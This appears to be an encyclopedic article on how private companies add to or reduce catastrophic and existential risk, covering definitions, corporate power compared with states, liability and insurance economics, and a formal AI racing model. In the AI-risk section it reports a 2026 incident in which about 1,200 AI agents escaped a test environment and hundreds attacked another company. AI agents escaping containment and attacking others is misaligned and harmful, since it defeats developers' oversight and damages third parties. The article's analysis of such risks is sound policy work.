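# The role of private companies in reducing catastrophic and existential risk

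## Catastrophic risk and the ways a company can reduce it

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills millions of people or does comparable damage across the world. Existential risk is the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses most of its future prospects. Governments have long treated preventing such events as their job, and they use armies, treaties and public health agencies to do it. Private companies matter too, because they own much of the technology involved. They train the most capable AI models, make DNA to order, and run data centres, satellites and networks that governments and hospitals depend on. Some companies create catastrophic risks, some could reduce risks that others create, and many do both.

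### What counts as a catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophic risk differ widely in how much harm they require. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gives no number, defining global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress wrote that definition in 2022 and ordered an assessment of such risks. The research organisation RAND carried it out, and *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) discusses a threshold of more than 10 million deaths or more than $10 trillion in damage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey with a much lower threshold of 1 million deaths or $100 billion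 in losses.

The gap affects how probability estimates should be read. In that survey, 272 experts on AI risk judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nobody added new safeguards. A catastrophic outcome need not be apocalyptic, since a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion.

A high death toll is not enough to make something a global catastrophe either. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, yet nobody calls them global catastrophes in this sense. The definition seems to require a new threat that could break the institutions that keep people fed and safe.

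Existential risk includes the risk of human extinction, but only if it is premature, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, as Greaves notes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) also includes futures in which people survive, such as a collapse without recovery or a technologically advanced society with some terrible and irreversible flaw.

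Bostrom uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why the category deserves separate treatment. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. The argument depends on counting future lives as heavily as present ones, an assumption that Bostrom states openly and that many people reject. A company's choices depend less on this assumption, since the checks that keep a pathogen out of the wrong hands, for example, are the same whether it would kill ten million people or everyone.

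Nuclear war is the best understood of the three most relevant examples. It could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, according to Willis and colleagues, and severe ecological damage could cause human extinction. Physicists understand the weapons' effects well, but nobody knows how likely nuclear war is. Published estimates for this century range from negligible to above 80%.

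An engineered pandemic would start with a pathogen that someone had deliberately altered to spread or kill more readily. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which arose naturally, killed 50 to 100 million people. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little evidence on how likely a deliberate or accidental release from a laboratory is.

Advanced AI is the least settled case. Grey and Segerie divide its dangers by cause. People may misuse a system, for instance to design a weapon. A system may pursue goals that its makers never intended, which researchers call misalignment. Harm may also build up across a whole society without any one party being responsible, for instance if people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer take them back. In 2024 Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence on the likelihood or consequences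 of these dangers, though there is somewhat more now. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but a developer did lose control of its own system, which is one step in the argument that AI could cause one.

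Low estimates call for some suspicion in all three cases. Bostrom's reasoning is that an analysis which finds a tiny risk may itself contain a mistake, so the real risk has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(analysis sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(analysis flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Once a company's estimate of the risk of disaster from its own product is low enough, the quality of the checking matters more than the estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that its engineers put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error, and that the chance of disaster given an error is one in a thousand. The possibility of error alone then contributes a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, a thousand times the engineers' figure.

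### Adding less risk, and reducing what others add

A company can stop adding to a risk or reduce a risk that others create. For example, an AI developer can hold back a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and a drug company can shorten the time needed to make a vaccine against that pathogen.

A company that holds back from dangerous work lowers the total danger only if no competitor does the work instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Elon Musk, the head of the AI developer xAI, has explained taking part in the AI race by saying he believes it would go on without him. The paper calls this a collective action problem, in which companies that fear the outcome keep racing because none of them can end the race alone. A vaccine, by contrast, protects people whatever its maker's rivals do. But someone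 has to pay for it, and most of the people it protects will never be customers.

Protective work can also add risk. A model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them, but it also helps attackers exploit them. A fair account of any company therefore has to weigh the risk it adds against the risk it reduces.

How much a company can do to reduce a catastrophic risk depends on the hazard. Willis and colleagues collected the known ways of reducing each risk. For nuclear war, they list lower international tension, fewer weapons, missile defences, shelters and food stockpiles. Nearly all of these are up to governments, with companies acting as suppliers at most. For AI, they list safer systems, a pause until safety protocols exist, monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw a system that goes wrong. A developer could take all of these steps itself. Pandemics fall between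 the two, since laboratories, drug makers and health ministries each control some of the ways to reduce the risk.

### Where a company stands

What a company can do depends on its position.

Developers of a dangerous technology have the most direct control over it, because they decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Saeri and colleagues sorted the world's 100 largest listed companies by their role in AI and counted 13 that build general-purpose models, including Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba. The count leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which are not listed on a stock exchange. The experts in the survey placed the greatest responsibility for dealing with AI risks on developers of general-purpose models and on governments and other bodies that set rules.

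Sellers of dangerous inputs supply something that a weapon or a hazardous project needs, such as synthetic DNA, certain chemicals or specialised computer chips. They do not design the final product, but they have the advantage of seeing the customer and the order before any harm occurs.

Infrastructure companies run the cloud services, satellites and networks that other people's projects depend on, so they can cut off a dangerous user or keep a threatened one connected. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts about how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to AI risks. The experts judged providers of computing power, cloud services and data the least vulnerable, and users and members of the public the most. Those providers do face some dangers, such as cyberattacks, but they generally have less reason to intervene than the people most at risk.

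Insurers and investors don't handle dangerous technology themselves, but they can put financial pressure on companies that do. An insurer can charge more for cover or refuse it, and an investor can demand changes or sell. Both need information that companies often don't disclose. Mandatory reporting may help. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after a law required them to report emissions each year. The comparison with AI is loose because there is no unit for measuring the danger of a model that is as easy to count as a tonne of carbon.

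One company can occupy several of these positions. The 100 companies fill a total of 187 positions across the four AI roles that Saeri and colleagues used: general-purpose developer, specialised developer, infrastructure provider and deployer. Overlap can help, because a company that both trains models and owns the data centres can enforce its own rules. It also creates a conflict of interest when the user that most needs restraining is another part of the same company.

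### Forms of participation

Companies have nine main ways to take part in reducing catastrophic risk:

- Internal safeguards: a company tests its products for dangerous uses and builds in protections.
- Supplier screening: a seller checks customers and orders before it sells something that could serve mass harm.
- Mutual inspection within an industry: competitors let one another, or an inspector they jointly appoint, examine their sites and records.
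- Support for treaties and laws: a company lobbies for binding rules, including rules that will cost it money.
- Defence of others in a crisis: a company uses its products or staff to protect people or institutions under attack.
- Refusal of certain customers: a company turns down buyers or uses that it considers too dangerous.
- Limited release or pause: a developer offers a product only to selected users, or stops work on it for a time.
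- Funding of research: a company pays for work on safety that it may never be able to sell.
- Disclosure: a company tells the public or a regulator which risks it has found and what it does about them.

Some of these measures have wide support in principle. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) cites a survey in which 98% of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society at least somewhat agreed that companies building human-level AI should assess risks before they release a model. It is easy to agree on that point, but the same paper reviews risk assessment methods from other dangerous industries and warns that they will not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI.

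A company can adopt most of the nine measures alone. Mutual inspection requires competitors to take part, and a pause often makes commercial sense only if competitors pause too, so these two measures raise economic and legal questions.

### The vocabulary of economics and law

An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a firm that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. A factory creates a harmful one when it empties waste into a river and pays nothing for the fish killed downstream. An employer creates a beneficial one when it vaccinates its staff and the neighbours fall ill less often. Catastrophic harm is an extreme case, because a company can lose no more than it has, while the public may lose far more. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues note that companies free to choose what they publish report the risks to their own finances and neglect those whose costs fall on the public.

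A public good is a benefit that nobody can be kept from enjoying, so each party has a reason to let others pay for it. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, would save the countries that did not help fund the mission as well as those that did. Much protection against catastrophe is also a public good, which gives companies an ongoing incentive to supply too little of it.

Self-regulation means rules that an industry or company sets and enforces on itself without being legally required to. For example, a trade association might expel members who fail its inspections. A voluntary commitment is a weaker measure, a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce as such, and breaking it brings little more than embarrassment. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish commitments called safety frameworks, which specify the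 safeguards that each dangerous capability triggers. International law does little to make such promises binding. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that human rights obligations fall on states and do not bind companies directly. National and regional laws have begun to do more. California, for example, now requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency.

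Antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that restrict competition. An AI developer may pause on its own, but if several agree to slow down together, their agreement may legally count as restricting output, whatever their motives. Holland & Knight consider this a serious risk under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, and find that existing exceptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

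The question became a practical one in September 2026, when the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow its pace and the heads of OpenAI and xAI backed him. Within ten days, a lawsuit accused four developers of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). No court had ruled on the allegation. AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

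Officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their remarks and distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Sharing technical warnings about threats looks legally safe, because American regulators said in 2014 that they were unlikely to object to companies doing this for cybersecurity. The 2014 statement does not resolve whether companies may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether such an agreement counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

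### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can test by experiment whether companies prevent extinction because, as Grey and Segerie point out, an existential catastrophe leaves no one to learn from it. All the evidence on companies' role is therefore indirect.

Economic theory can show what follows from given incentives, such as why a profit-seeking firm would spend too little on protection, but not how large the shortfall is or whether real managers behave like those in the model. Industrial case studies help with these questions because they can establish that an industry changed course, and often why. But there are few of them, they tend to cover famous successes and failures, and what worked for a chemical that every buyer could identify may not work for software.

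Tests of safeguards come closest to an experiment. A researcher places a suspicious order to see whether the seller ships it. The result is solid evidence of how that seller responds to that trick, but it doesn't show how many real attackers exist or whether a refused attacker would buy elsewhere.

The reasons people give in interviews and surveys may differ from their actual motives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Because the survey measures opinion, it is good evidence that worry is common among specialists but weak evidence about the true odds.

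Audits of company documents allow comparison across hundreds of firms, and anyone can repeat them. But as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, a company may manage a risk well without mentioning it in its documents, or describe a risk at length without acting on it.

Reports of what companies did in wars, or during the development of AI, show how they behaved when something was at stake. They seldom show what would have happened otherwise, and they often rely mainly on the company's own statements, which call for some caution. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he may well mean it. But *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes how such talk can help a company by making its products look powerful, attracting investment and giving its executives more say in regulation. A company that gives up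 money by delaying a profitable product provides stronger evidence of concern than one that only issues a warning, though the product may simply not have been ready.

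## Whether technology firms have power comparable to states

A company that owns servers, satellites or AI models has some power over everyone who depends on them. Some political scientists and lawyers argue that the largest technology firms now rival states in power. If they are right, these firms could provide protection that people usually expect from governments, but a government might struggle to stop one that created danger.

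### The technopolar argument

The best-known version of the claim that technology firms have power comparable to states comes from "The Technopolar Moment", a 2021 essay in *Foreign Affairs* by Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group. Scholars of international relations call a world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on how many great powers dominate it. In Bremmer's technopolar world, a handful of companies are among those powers. Eurasia Group's *Technopolarity* (2023) names Amazon, Apple, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent.

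The argument depends on the idea of sovereignty over digital space. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer argues that technology companies created this space, write its rules and own its infrastructure, while governments have only limited power there. His main example is the aftermath of the attack on the U.S. Capitol in January 2021. On their own initiative, Facebook and Twitter removed President Trump, payment companies such as PayPal and Stripe cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google banned Parler, a social network that rioters had used.

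Eurasia Group attributes the companies' power to their influence over people and the infrastructure they provide. The companies decide much of what billions of users see and shape their economic opportunities, and governments now rely on private cloud services, payment systems and telecommunications. Infrastructure matters more for catastrophic risk, because keeping a hospital's network running can save lives, while closing an account rarely does.

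Bremmer accepts that companies such as the East India Company, Exxon and the German chemical firm IG Farben have influenced world politics before, but he thinks today's firms are different because the older ones worked in physical space and through governments. LaForge (2025), in *Big Tech's Foreign Policy Takeover*, points out that the East India Company had an army and at one point ruled the Indian subcontinent, while American technology firms have neither armies nor territory. The East India Company is therefore an awkward example for Bremmer, since by the traditional measures it was much more like a state than today's firms are.

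Bremmer's position has shifted. In 2023 he told Marketplace, in *Forget the U.S. and China*, that companies, not governments, were the sovereign actors "in the digital space", but added that governments still mattered. In an excerpt from his 2025 essay published by The Living Library, he extended the companies' sovereignty to "increasingly, the physical world". Yet in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, a summary of the same essay, Bremmer also describes governments taking back control. Washington banned exports of advanced chips and blacklisted Chinese firms, and Beijing reined in its technology sector completely. Apple, which depends on open markets, suffered, while Microsoft and Palantir benefited from their close ties to the U.S. government.

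Bremmer now sees a hybrid order in which a few US firms and their leaders are merging with the state, while firms in China serve the Communist Party. He presents this as the trend he originally described speeding up, but it also looks like a partial retreat, because a company whose power depends on its closeness to one government is hardly a separate sovereign.

### Versions from law and security studies

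*Digital Switzerlands* (Eichensehr, 2019) takes its title from Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who said in 2017 that technology companies needed to become a "Digital Switzerland". Eichensehr finds two claims in the phrase, parity, meaning that the companies are the equals of the governments that try to regulate them, and neutrality, meaning that they don't take sides between governments.

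Her best evidence for parity is the companies' own operations against hackers and criminals. In 2014 Cisco, FireEye, Microsoft and several others exposed a hacking group that they linked to Chinese intelligence, and they and their partners removed more than 43,000 installations of its tools from computers. They planned and ran the operation without law enforcement. Microsoft has also shut down botnets, networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

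To take over a botnet, however, Microsoft first has to sue the operators and persuade a judge. Eichensehr replies that the U.S. government also goes to court for this purpose, so needing a court order doesn't make the work less state-like. That is a fair point about the work, but it is weaker as an argument about power, because Microsoft has no courts of its own and must rely on the state's.

Eichensehr herself says that the companies don't match states on the main points. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory, and the companies have neither the monopoly nor the territory. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguished several kinds of sovereignty, including recognition by other states and the exclusion of outside authorities. Countries generally don't recognise the companies as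 equals, although Denmark has appointed an ambassador to them. The companies also can't exclude outside authority, because every office and data centre is in some state's territory.

Companies' neutrality is also limited. Officials at FireEye, an American security company, admitted in 2018 that they remove American and allied intruders from customers' systems but don't publicise those intrusions. Eichensehr therefore describes a triangle of companies, users and governments, in which a company sometimes sides with its users against a government and sometimes with a government against its users.

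A newer version of this argument concerns AI and war. In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) argues that three factors leave governments less free to decide for themselves whether to use force: a few companies hold most of the data, connectivity, energy, computing capacity and workforce that AI systems need; decisions about national security increasingly happen inside those companies; and their algorithms shape public opinion about war.

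There is good evidence that cloud infrastructure is concentrated in a few firms. Hammond-Errey cites an estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the global cloud infrastructure market. Australia, her main concern, had under 1% of the world's supercomputing capacity in 2022, and in 2024 its government announced an A$2 billion partnership with Amazon to store classified military and intelligence data.

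Her evidence on public opinion is weaker. She acknowledges that it is hard to establish how platforms affect people's views. She also cites the fact that 97% of Russians did not believe that Russian separatists shot down the airliner MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. But the Russian state controlled most of what they saw, so the example is better evidence of a government's power over information than of a company's.

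Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, explains how the balance of power between governments and companies shifted. In the twentieth century, governments played a key role in developing microelectronics, radar, satellite navigation and the internet. Companies now often lead in cloud computing, advanced semiconductors, biometrics and autonomous systems. Data and talent have also shifted toward companies. Brokers sell far more information about people than U.S. intelligence agencies could lawfully collect by other means, and agencies now use contractors even for core intelligence work. Kris notes exceptions, such as cryptography, where states are probably still ahead.

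Companies have long supplied governments, so Kris also has to explain why today's suppliers can refuse them. One reason he gives is that a traditional arms maker depends on sales to its own government and approved allies, while Microsoft or Amazon has civilian and foreign customers and can afford to lose a contract. He also argues that a government can use a tank it has bought as it likes, but needs the supplier's cooperation every day to use a cloud service. Finally, regulation is lighter than it was when a monopoly such as the telephone company AT&T had little choice but to comply.

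Kris sees governments pushing back at the same time. The U.S. Defense Department now wants contracts that permit "any lawful use" of what it buys, and the government has reportedly taken equity stakes in key firms. He does not expect a return to a stable balance.

### What states still hold

Critics of the technopolar argument point out that companies exist only because governments allow them to. Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied to Bremmer in a November 2021 column, excerpted in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argues that governments gave corporations limited liability and legal personhood and enforce the rules that every bank and technology firm relies on. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly couldn't buy the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sale. States also control the legitimate use of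 force, and in an emergency people turn to them rather than to the head of Apple.

A year later, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, Drezner tested the argument against recent events. China had asserted control over TikTok to prevent its sale to an American buyer, and one insider said that Beijing would rather see the company die than be sold. The U.S. imposed new limits on chip exports even though they hurt Apple and Intel. When Elon Musk bought Twitter, a European commissioner reminded him that European rules applied, and Musk didn't object. Drezner concedes that technology firms have some independent effect on world politics. But he recalls that Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye made a similar case for multinational corporations half a century ago, and that decades of later research found no transformation of world politics.

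Taxation shows how the power of states differs from that of technology firms. Hammond-Errey cites a calculation that Amazon collected $117 billion in fees from merchants in 2022, more than most states raise in tax. The fees resemble a tax for a merchant with nowhere else to sell. But a merchant who leaves Amazon loses sales, while a person who refuses to pay tax can lose property or go to prison. The Week also points out that governments can break up technology companies and that the reverse has not happened.

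Bremmer had already conceded much of this in 2021. Corporations are "state creations", he wrote, and their servers, money and staff are all on some state's territory. He therefore disagrees with Walt and Drezner mostly about whether states will use their power, and states clearly have more power than he first expected them to use.

The critics are convincing about an open fight between a large state and a firm on its territory, but they have less to say about cases where no such fight takes place. A government may learn of a company's decision too late to change it, or depend on the company so heavily that punishing it would hurt the government more than the company. It may also lack jurisdiction, as small countries whose ministries run on American software usually do.

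Hammond-Errey reports that in May 2025 Microsoft blocked the official email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, and offers this as an example of how much a technology provider can do. Microsoft had the ability to cut the prosecutor off, but it acted under pressure from the United States, which had already imposed sanctions on him. For countries outside the United States, American companies' power and American state power can be hard to tell apart.

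### Why comparisons of size mislead

Many claims about corporate power rest on size. As World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won’t Run the World* observes, people often call corporations "colossal" next to smaller countries. The usual method is to set a company's revenue beside a country's gross domestic product (GDP), and these are different kinds of quantity. GDP counts value added, which is what a producer adds to the things it buys from others:

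value added = revenue − goods and services bought from other firms

If a shop buys a radio for $70 and sells it for $100, its revenue is $100 but its value added is at most $30. The manufacturer and its suppliers added the other $70. GDP counts each contribution once, whereas the revenues of the shop and the manufacturer add up to $170 for a single $100 radio.

Comparing a company's revenue with a country's GDP overstates the company's size, because GDP counts only value added, while revenue includes money the company pays to other firms for goods and services. Hammond-Errey says that Amazon's figure of $514 billion for 2022 exceeds the GDP of many countries. She describes it as the value of goods that passed through Amazon, but it is the company's total revenue, including cloud services. It equals about a third of Australia's GDP, which she puts at $1.55 trillion in 2021. If, purely for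 illustration, Amazon paid 60% of its revenue to other firms, its value added would be $206 billion, or about 13% of Australia's GDP. At 70%, it would be $154 billion, or 10%. Amazon would still be enormous, but the usual comparison would have overstated its size by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3.

Stock market value is even less comparable to GDP. The five largest American technology firms were worth $9.5 trillion at their peak in 2021, more than six times Australia's GDP, but market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP measures one year's output. By April 2023 the same firms were worth $7.7 trillion, about a fifth less, but they probably did not lose a fifth of their power over governments.

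A fairer method compares company revenue with government revenue. Eichensehr cites a ranking by the campaign group Global Justice Now, based on 2015 data, in which 70 of the top 100 entries were corporations and 30 were countries. Apple came 25th, ahead of Switzerland. But a government can decide how to spend most of its revenue, at least in principle, while a retailer owes most of its revenue to suppliers. Revenue is also a poor measure of geopolitical power, since it places Walmart 15th and Shell 18th, far above Microsoft at 92nd and Alphabet at 132nd.

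Comparisons of population have a similar weakness. In 2018 Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users, more than the population of China. One decision by Facebook could affect that many people, but users aren't the company's subjects, since they can leave and many belong to several platforms at once. Eichensehr agrees that the companies' power over individuals is much thinner than a state's.

The largest technology firms now plan investments comparable in size to national military budgets. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, 77% more than the year before. According to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm research institute, governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025. The four companies' planned spending equals about a quarter of that world total, about three-quarters of the $954 billion spent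 by the United States, and more than twice the estimated $336 billion spent by China.

These figures show that four companies can raise money on a scale that very few governments match, so a lack of funds is a poor excuse for neglecting safety. They do not measure the ability to coerce. Military budgets pay for soldiers, fuel and weapons, while the companies are mostly buying chips and buildings that have to earn a return. The totals also cover different things, since a military budget includes wages and capital spending does not. The four firms compete with one another, and no one person controls the $725 billion. Each data centre it pays for will also stand on land where a government can cut off the power.

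### Who creates the hazards

For catastrophic risk, wealth matters less than control over the things that could cause a catastrophe. Much early research on the subject focused on individuals and small groups who might want to kill everyone, such as apocalyptic cults. Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature for such groups in 2023 and found none with both the will and the means to destroy humanity by a direct attack. But they thought a group might one day sabotage protective work, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid.

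Sandberg and Nelson (2020) modeled a biological attack as a chain of steps, from the initial idea through building and testing a weapon to evading capture and scaling up. Failure at any step ends the attempt, so an attacker's means matter a great deal. In an invented example, an actor with a 90% chance of success at each of five steps would complete the chain 59% of the time (0.9⁵), while one with a 10% chance at each would complete it once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵). A thousand of the weak actors together would then be far less dangerous than one strong one. The model suggests that powerful actors account for most of the risk from deliberate attacks now, though technology could change that by making the steps easier.

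The researcher Luke Kemp extended the point in 2021 to harm that nobody intends. He argued that large institutions drive most existential risk, because only they have the resources to build nuclear arsenals, change the climate or develop the most advanced AI. He named military-industrial complexes, the fossil fuel industry and large technology companies. Profit and competition lead such institutions to accept some risk of a catastrophe they don't want, and much of the damage would fall on other people.

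The argument comparing technology firms with states is about who has the capacity to do harm. It does not measure each actor's share or rank companies above states. Governments own all nuclear weapons, and private developers build the most capable AI systems.

### Three tests of power

Comparing technology firms with states is more useful when the question is about a particular action than about a company as a whole. Three tests can distinguish a firm's power from its size.

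1. **Does the firm control something that states need?** The best measure is how long a government would take to find a replacement. A ministry with three interchangeable cloud suppliers is in a much stronger position than one with a single supplier. This is why Kris suggests that governments spread large programmes across several vendors.
2. **Can the firm decide alone?** The platforms that removed Trump in 2021 needed nobody's permission. Microsoft can't seize a botnet without a judge, and Nvidia can't sell its best chips in China if Washington forbids it.
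3. **Can the firm withstand a government that objects?** Much depends on which government it is. Apple removed a Koran app at China's request, as The Week notes, because it wanted to stay in the Chinese market. A firm can hold out if it wins in court, if it can afford to leave the country, or if the government needs it too much to punish it.

An ordinary arms maker passes the test of need but usually fails the other two. A social network can pass the test of deciding alone without controlling anything a state would need in an emergency. A firm has power comparable to a state's only if it passes all three tests, and only over the action in question.

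Whether a company can withstand a government is the hardest test to apply, because the answer is unclear until a government challenges the company. The platforms' action against Trump does not settle this, since Congress and the courts did not try to reverse it. Open disputes are much better evidence. Two of the clearest are over Musk's limits on the use of his Starlink satellites in Ukraine and the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company barred some military uses of its model.

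## Why firms supply too little protection against catastrophe, and when they supply more

A firm may lose money by preventing a catastrophe. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and cuts the chance of a $10 trillion loss by 0.01 percentage points. On average it prevents $1 billion of damage (0.0001 × $10 trillion), ten times its cost, so society should want it. Whether a firm buys it depends on how much of that $1 billion the firm itself would otherwise bear.

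If no law makes a firm pay for harm to others, it will supply close to no protection against catastrophe, because nearly all of the loss falls on people outside the firm. Future generations, who would bear part of that loss, can't sue or boycott the firm.

### The judgment-proof problem

The usual remedy for an externality of this kind is liability. If courts make a firm pay for the harm it causes, the firm has a reason to prevent it. But a firm can't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it can't pay what a court orders, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to incentives. A firm treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, the safeguard is therefore worth

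value to the firm = reduction in risk × the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets

A firm worth $50 billion gains $5 million from the safeguard (0.0001 × $50 billion) and doesn't buy it, while a firm worth $1.5 trillion gains $150 million and does. The purchase is worthwhile only for firms worth more than $1 trillion, and very few companies have ever been worth that much.

Even this example overstates the effect of liability law, because it assumes that courts still function after a $10 trillion disaster and always identify the firm responsible. If the large firm expected a 50% chance of escaping judgment, its gain would drop to $75 million and it would decline too. A large firm might also put the dangerous project into a small subsidiary, so that only the subsidiary's assets are at stake.

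Shavell distinguishes two mistakes a judgment-proof firm makes. It takes too little care, and it takes on dangerous projects it should avoid. His example of the second is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The $50 billion firm in the invented example could make the same mistake. Suppose its project has a 0.5% chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $250 million, so it will go ahead if it expects to earn $1 billion.

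A firm's incentive to take care depends heavily on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell shows that negligence gives judgment-proof firms a stronger incentive, because taking proper care eliminates their liability rather than just making it less likely. If a court would require the $100 million safeguard and nothing more, buying it saves the $50 billion firm its full $250 million of expected liability, compared with $5 million under strict liability, so the firm buys it.

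That is a large improvement, but the firm will comply only while everything the court expects of it costs less than about $250 million in total. A careful firm also pays nothing for the danger that remains, so it still has too much reason to start the project. Finally, somebody has to know what proper care is, which is a serious difficulty for advanced AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that even people who understand a system's technical details may be unable to measure how safe it is.

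### When insurance helps

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance, even though an insurer can pay what the firm cannot. If the $50 billion firm insured itself against the full $10 trillion, 99.5% of its premium would pay for losses that it would never have borne.

A government could make insurance compulsory. The effect depends on whether the insurer can see how careful the firm is. If it can, it will set the premium to match, so the $100 million safeguard will cut a fair premium by $1 billion and even the small firm will buy it. If it can't, the premium will be the same whatever the firm does. Since insurance also protects the firm's own assets, the firm then takes no care at all in Shavell's model, and compulsory insurance can be worse than none. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it would weaken the deterrent.

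Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also considered allowing only firms with enough assets to take part in a dangerous activity. This keeps out firms that could cause harm they can't pay for, but it also excludes some that would have been willing to pay for the expected harm they cause. If the activity could cause a $10 trillion loss, the requirement would amount to a ban, because no firm has that much in assets. No insurer has that much either, so compulsory cover would have to be capped well below the full loss, and above the cap the insurer would be judgment-proof too.

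Other remedies hold someone besides the firm responsible. A court can hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary. If the $50 billion firm had a fully liable parent worth $3 trillion, the safeguard would be worth $300 million to the parent, which could order the firm to buy it. Criminal law can deter managers who fear prison more than the firm's bankruptcy. Regulators can also require the safeguard. If they know what to require, this makes the firm take enough care, but it still leaves the firm with too much reason to start dangerous projects.

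### What racing adds

Now suppose the safeguard also delays the product, and the delay costs the firm 0.1% of its value. For the $1.5 trillion firm, that is $1.5 billion, ten times the $150 million it gains from the lower risk, so it now refuses a safeguard it was willing to pay for without the delay.

How much the delay costs society depends on where the $1.5 billion goes. If the delay destroys that much real value, the safeguard costs society $1.6 billion in all and prevents only $1 billion of damage, so the firm is right to decline it. But much of the firm's loss may be sales that its competitors make instead. Society loses little when customers buy elsewhere, and the firm's refusal is then a mistake from society's point of view. If all the firms delayed together, none would lose sales to the others.

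*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of this pressure. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

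A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. It also makes its own system more dangerous, which costs it ε/n, because it had a one-in-n chance of winning anyway. Teams stop trimming when the gain equals the cost:

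s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

Safety can't exceed 1, so if µ is larger than e × n, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n). It rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as capability matters more relative to risk-taking. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
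|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
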